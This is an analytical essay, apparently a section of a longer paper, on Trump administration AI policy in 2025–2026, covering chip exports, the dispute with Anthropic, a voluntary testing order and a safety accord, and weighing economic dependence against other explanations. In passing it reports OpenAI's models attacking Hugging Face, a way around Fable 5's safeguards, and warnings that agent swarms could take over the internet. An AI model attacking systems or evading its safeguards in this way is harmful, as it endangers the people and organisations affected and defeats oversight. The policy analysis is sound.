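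This should help companies more than it helps share prices, because investors react when they learn of a rule, not when it takes effect. Suppose a rule will permanently reduce a company's profits by 5%, its profits grow by 3% a year, and investors want an 8% return. If the rule begins immediately, the shares should fall by 5%. If it begins in four years, they should fall by

5% × (1.03 / 1.08)⁴ ≈ 4.1%

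The delay prevents less than a fifth of the loss. For a company with faster-growing profits, it would prevent even less, because more of the company's value comes from later years.

British banks had a much larger reaction. Schäfer and colleagues found that when the government postponed a reform separating ordinary banking from investment banking until after the 2015 election, the banks' shares rose in two days by almost 9 percentage points more than the wider market explained. A delay of a few years can hardly explain such a jump unless investors had expected the reform to be extremely expensive. They may have thought that a later government would weaken or drop it. The reform took effect in 2019, but a long timetable gives an industry more chances to lobby for repeal.

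Delay is particularly dangerous for AI because models may improve faster than the rules take effect. A four-year timetable that suits a bank could leave several generations of frontier models without safeguards. Phasing in a rule is therefore easiest to justify when companies must build new systems to comply, as with detailed audits. A requirement to report serious incidents could start at once because it needs little preparation.

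## What the executive did about AI in 2025 and 2026, and what explains it

Between January 2025 and December 2026 the Trump administration opposed binding safety rules for the AI industry as a whole, yet it took costly action against two of the industry's largest companies. Economic dependence helps explain this combination, because a country can depend on an industry without depending on any one company in it. But Trump's dislike of regulation explains more of what the administration did. He promised to repeal AI rules before the data-centre boom had contributed much to economic growth, and he balked at a voluntary testing scheme that would have cost investors very little.

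| Date | What the executive did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Revoked Joe Biden's AI order | Removed duties from all developers |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in China | Restricted one company |
| July 2025 | Published the AI Action Plan; agreed to allow H20 sales again | Mostly loosened |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200; ordered action against state AI laws | Loosened |
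| February–March 2026 | Stopped federal use of Anthropic's models; called the company a supply-chain risk | Restricted one company |
| June 2, 2026 | Created a voluntary testing scheme | No binding duty |
| June 12–30, 2026 | Applied export controls to two Anthropic models | Restricted one company |
| September 29, 2026 | Signed a safety accord with six companies | No binding duty |
| December 3, 2026 | Agreed dates for carrying out the accord | No binding duty |

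### Rules for the whole industry

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, when AI shares were already rising but the data-centre boom had barely begun. The 2024 Republican platform objected that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, an ideological complaint rather than an economic one. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

The administration set out its AI policy in *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations aimed to speed up AI development and construction. But the plan also acknowledged some dangers from AI. It recommended that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the government fund research into how models work and how to control them.

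In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order said companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Congress had refused to block such laws in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

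The administration targeted state AI regulation broadly. If fear of a slump had been its only motive, it could have concentrated on the few state rules that would cost companies a lot. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said at Davos in January 2026 that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could lose America the AI race. That complaint makes some economic sense, since many rules that are cheap individually can be expensive to follow together. The administration was also flexible when a favoured company wanted state rules. Semafor reported in May that the White House had given OpenAI permission to pursue regulation at the state level.

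### Chip exports to China

On April 9, 2025, the day Trump paused most of his tariffs after a market slump, his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. The company announced the requirement on April 15 and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, cutting its market value by nearly $190 billion.

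This fits poorly with a simple account in which economic dependence deters regulation. The president had just retreated from one policy because of the markets, yet he let his officials impose another that investors were sure to dislike. However, the second policy was much smaller in scale. China had supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year. If Nvidia permanently lost 13% of its value, the S&P 500 would fall by only about 1%, even at the company's weight in early November 2026.

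The administration then reversed itself, agreeing in July to let H20 sales resume and approving the H200 in December, in return for a share of the revenue. Economic dependence on AI would create pressure for such a reversal, but so would lobbying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had campaigned against the ban and met Trump shortly before the July decision. Officials also linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare earths.

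Competition with China can justify either restricting chip exports or allowing them. Supporters of export limits want to deny China computing power, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for selling China older chips so that its developers would stay reliant on American technology. An explanation that fits both a ban and its removal is hard to disprove. It is more convincing for the most advanced chips, because Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia's newer Blackwell models were not part of the deal, even though selling them would have earned Nvidia more.

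### The measures against Anthropic

Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after the company refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of them. On March 4 the Pentagon notified Anthropic of its designation as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) explains that the government normally reserves this designation for foreign adversaries, and that it endangered a $200 million contract. The designation also barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work.

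The administration took these measures to punish a company for keeping limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not to regulate AI safety. They still show that it was willing to hurt a leading AI developer during the boom.

The directive that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12 was closer to a safety rule. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. The company said officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could give users some of the hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would also work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

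The government ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes. It had kept a powerful model off the market for 18 days because of a security risk, something Trump would refuse to do by law three months later.

Anthropic was not listed on a stock exchange at the time, so it had no share price to fall. This reduced the political risk but did not remove it, because a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and Amazon and Google, both large parts of the S&P 500, owned stakes in it. More importantly, customers who lost access to Anthropic's models could move to OpenAI or Google, so total spending on chips and data centres would hardly change. By contrast, Anthropic warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to everyone.

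Dependence is therefore consistent with the Anthropic measures but does not explain them. Hostility to the company is a better explanation. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, had publicly attacked it, and Sacks had called it "woke". On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations was unlawful. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with a company it called a potential saboteur.

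The courts have not settled the dispute. Michael said after the ruling that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On September 25 an appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

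Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If share prices restrain the executive, it should treat Anthropic more gently now that millions of savers can lose money on it. The shares have traded for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether it has.

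### The testing order that Trump postponed

Events in May 2026 best show how the arguments reached the president. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, and several departments spent weeks drafting an order on testing. It would have let developers voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. On May 21, Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due, after speaking to Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

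People close to the decision gave three different reasons for it:

- The economy. *Silicon override* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the callers had warned Trump about slowing a technology at the heart of the US economy.
- China. Trump told reporters that America was leading and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.
- Dislike of regulation. A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

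The first account is the closest thing to a direct record of Trump hearing the dependence argument before a decision on AI safety. As with Henry Ford and Richard Nixon, it proves only that the president heard the argument, and the third account suggests that Trump needed little persuading.

Concern about the economy also gave little reason to oppose the draft, since a voluntary test costs almost nothing to a company that can decline it. But Sacks reportedly told Trump that the scheme would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. If investors expect the same, a harmless scheme can lower share prices now because of the rule that may follow. However, the same reasoning would justify blocking any first step toward regulation, however small, so it is hard to distinguish from opposition to regulation on principle.

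The administration's economic officials did not lead the resistance either. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly criticized Hassett's idea and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". However, Semafor found that the callers had sympathizers among Hassett's staff and in the vice president's office.

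Twelve days later Trump signed the weaker June order. He accepted a testing scheme once the access period was 30 days instead of 90 and the text explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

### Officials who made the economic argument

Sacks made the argument most openly. On November 24, 2025, while he was still in the White House, he cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI-related investment had accounted for about half of recent growth. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reported that some readers took this as a request for a bailout. Sacks denied the next day that he was asking for one.

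At a meeting with lawmakers and technology executives near the end of his time in office, he criticized efforts to slow AI because of "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to the Journal's account, which Bove quotes. In May 2026, about a month after stepping down, he wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." He concluded that stopping AI progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

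In the May post, Sacks comes close to stating the dependence claim as political advice. He tells a president to ignore what voters say about AI because they will punish a slump more. But he was comparing growth with a complete stop, which hardly anyone had proposed. His posts contain little about the cost of testing or reporting.

He also changed his emphasis to suit the occasion. At Davos, between the two posts, he mainly warned about losing to China. Someone who already opposes a policy can collect arguments against it, and the ones he makes in public may not be the ones that first convinced him. The economic argument could still matter a great deal if it persuaded others, including a president who had no strong view on how to test AI models.

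### The September dispute and the accord

The companies themselves called for oversight after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July 2026. Dario Amodei warned in September that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government to help with international coordination.

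Trump answered on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over a speaker that robots would not take over. Basu reports that the previous week Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated campaign tied to the elections.

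Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The other signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The one-page accord calls for four layers of protection: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations" (Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)). Amodei called it "a start".

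A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On December 3 its members met the six companies and agreed the first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
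- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so a weak standard would be easy to meet.

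Trump has not publicly offered to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to protect a joint slowdown from antitrust suits, which would have been the best test of his willingness to act. The accord instead calls for each company to supervise itself, which needs no antitrust protection and does not limit the pace of development.

### Share prices around the announcements

Share prices moved little during the September dispute. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14, but four days later the S&P 500 was still up 11% for the year, the Nasdaq 13% and Nvidia 18%, according to ABC News. The warnings did not cause a fall close to the 4.4% drop that followed the midterms.

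Share prices respond to the expected cost of a rule multiplied by the change in its probability, so a small fall doesn't show that investors thought regulation would cost companies little. If a limit on training runs would lower AI shares by 20%, and the executives' warnings raised its chance from 2% to 5%, AI shares should fall by 0.6%. Trump rejected regulation so firmly and quickly that investors had reason to think its probability had barely changed. His posts may even have limited the fall. The warnings could also have lowered prices by making investors more worried about AI itself, with or without new rules.

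The accord is an even worse subject for an event study. Basu recounts that on the same day, September 29, investors learned that OpenAI would delay its share sale and that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Details of Anthropic's plans to sell shares had also just leaked. Any move in AI shares that day would combine the effects of the accord with those of the other news.

The clearest price reaction to a government measure was the 7% fall in Nvidia's shares in April 2025 over an export limit, because investors could estimate the lost sales fairly easily and the news came from the company rather than a politician's speech. But the fall is a poor guide to what a testing rule would cost. An export limit removes a known group of customers, whereas a testing rule would affect chip sales only if developers bought less computing power.

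### Five explanations and what they predict

The five explanations often lead to the same policy, so it helps to compare what each predicts about timing, targets and form.

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic dependence | Resistance grows with the industry | Measures against single companies are easier than rules for all | Cheap rules pass and costly ones fail |
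| Competition with China | Policy follows the size of America's lead | China's access to chips and models | Strict export controls, few limits at home |
| Ideology and disbelief | Resistance from the start, less after incidents if disbelief is the cause | Cheap and costly rules alike | Self-regulation or nothing |
| Lobbying and donations | Changes follow calls and meetings | Companies without access | Whatever well-connected companies request |
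| Personal gain | Changes follow officials' investments | Rivals of companies they own | Protection for those companies |

Ideology explains the timing best, since Trump opposed AI rules in 2023 and still does. It also explains his resistance to low-cost measures, including the first testing order, better than economic dependence does. Republican voters probably aren't the source of his opposition. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release.

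But Trump has no general objection to government interference in business. His administration took shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's revenue, pulled Anthropic's models from the market, and helped choose Nvidia's chief executive. He seems to object to fixed rules more than to power over companies, which is consistent with his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. This preference also fits Fred Block's prediction that officials will choose the forms of regulation that offend investors least and add most to their own power, so it doesn't fully show whether ideology or economic dependence explains his policy.

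Disbelief in the risks is only part of the explanation. The September posts dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity. They did not deny that it could help hackers, and the June order had already acknowledged "new national security considerations". Policy also responded to evidence of that danger. Officials drafted the testing order after seeing what Mythos could do, and the accord followed the Hugging Face attack. The disbelief account predicts such responses even when the economy depends heavily on AI, as it did then. But both measures remained voluntary, so either the evidence was not strong enough for Trump or something else was holding him back.

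Trump cites China more often than any other reason. Rivalry with China is a sensible reason to oppose a one-sided slowdown, since Chinese developers would not have to follow an American rule. It is a less convincing reason to oppose incident reporting, which would hardly slow anyone. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who briefly served in the administration, observed in June that it also fits badly with selling H200 chips to China. He could not understand why officials who favoured exporting advanced chips to China wanted to keep British users away from America's best models.

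Lobbying explains the sudden postponement in May, and probably part of the change on chip exports. It also fits the targeting of Anthropic, which had few friends in the White House. Donations are harder to connect to decisions. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political group that supports Trump. OpenAI then backed the May testing order and lost. In September Musk and Altman both wanted more oversight, and Trump refused, though Musk got his way when he asked Trump to do less. Lobbyists seem to have succeeded mainly when they pushed Trump in a direction he already favoured.

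The timing of chip policy gives some support to personal gain as an explanation. The administration restricted H20 sales when Trump probably owned few Nvidia shares, and it approved H200 sales after his holdings had grown. But it had already agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, before his largest known purchase of Nvidia shares in August. Personal gain also does little to explain why he opposed AI rules in 2023.

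Dependence is most useful for explaining why the executive treats single companies differently from the industry as a whole. It twice imposed a serious loss on one company, Nvidia in April 2025 and Anthropic in June 2026, but it has never imposed a comparable loss on the whole industry. Ideology doesn't easily explain that difference, since recalling a commercial model is far more intrusive than requiring companies to report incidents. But a preference for personal discretion could explain it, and so could a grudge against Anthropic.

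The accord is much weaker evidence than it may appear, because a voluntary agreement was likely under almost every explanation. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that dependence strongly influences Trump's AI policy. If a voluntary accord was 90% likely with that influence and 80% likely without it, the accord should raise the estimate only to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

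Trump's intervention at Nvidia in November deserves more weight, because most presidents would not help to reinstate a company's chief executive during a security inquiry. If the intervention was 30% likely with a strong influence from dependence and 10% likely without it, the estimated probability of a strong influence would rise from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one unusual decision can be more informative than several predictable ones. However, the intervention concerned a share price rather than a safety rule.

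### The bills in Congress

New bills could separate the explanations better. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. All three would set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The other two also contain stricter measures:

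- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Each bill would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department, so the department that manages the government's Intel shares could also block a model.

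Democrats will control Congress from January but will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Trump's response could decide what becomes law. If he is mainly concerned about economic dependence on AI, he would probably fight the SAFE AI Act's limits on capabilities much harder than the evaluations in all three bills, and he might accept a bill containing only duties that cost companies little, such as incident reporting. If he objects to regulation itself, he would probably oppose all of these measures. If he is mainly concerned about China, he might accept the liability provisions and capability limits once China agreed to something similar.

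The SAFE AI Act's timetable would also make it unattractive to a president who watches share prices. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, around the next presidential election. Investors would react when Trump signed the bill, but most of the protection would come under his successor.
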